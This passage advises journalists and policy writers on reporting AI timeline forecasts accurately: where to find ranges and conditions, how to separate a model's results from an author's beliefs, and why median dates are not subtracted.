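Journalists and policy writers can fill many of the gaps themselves. A useful test is to try to complete the sentence "There is a __% chance that it takes longer than __ years, if __." If they can't, they can look in the following places:

- **Footnotes and column headings.** Searching a report for "conditional", "percentile" and "median" takes a minute, and in Davidson's case it finds both the range and the requirement about 2100.
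- **A second table.** The model's results and the author's beliefs may be a few paragraphs apart and look almost identical at the median.
- **The page the number came from.** A figure from a website with sliders is probably the result of a single run, and may use inputs that the lead author doesn't accept.
- **The top of the original post.** The AI Futures Project's correction now begins with a link to its April 2026 forecasts. Those have since been replaced as well, so it is worth checking the group's newest post too.
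- **The previous forecast.** Before writing that someone has changed their mind, check that both figures use the same statistic, milestone and forecaster.

Writers shouldn't calculate a duration by subtracting one median date from another. If they can't find the range for an estimate, the modeler may be able to provide it by email. Otherwise, they can describe the estimate as "one model's central estimate, published without a range", which is accurate and only a few words longer than "experts predict".
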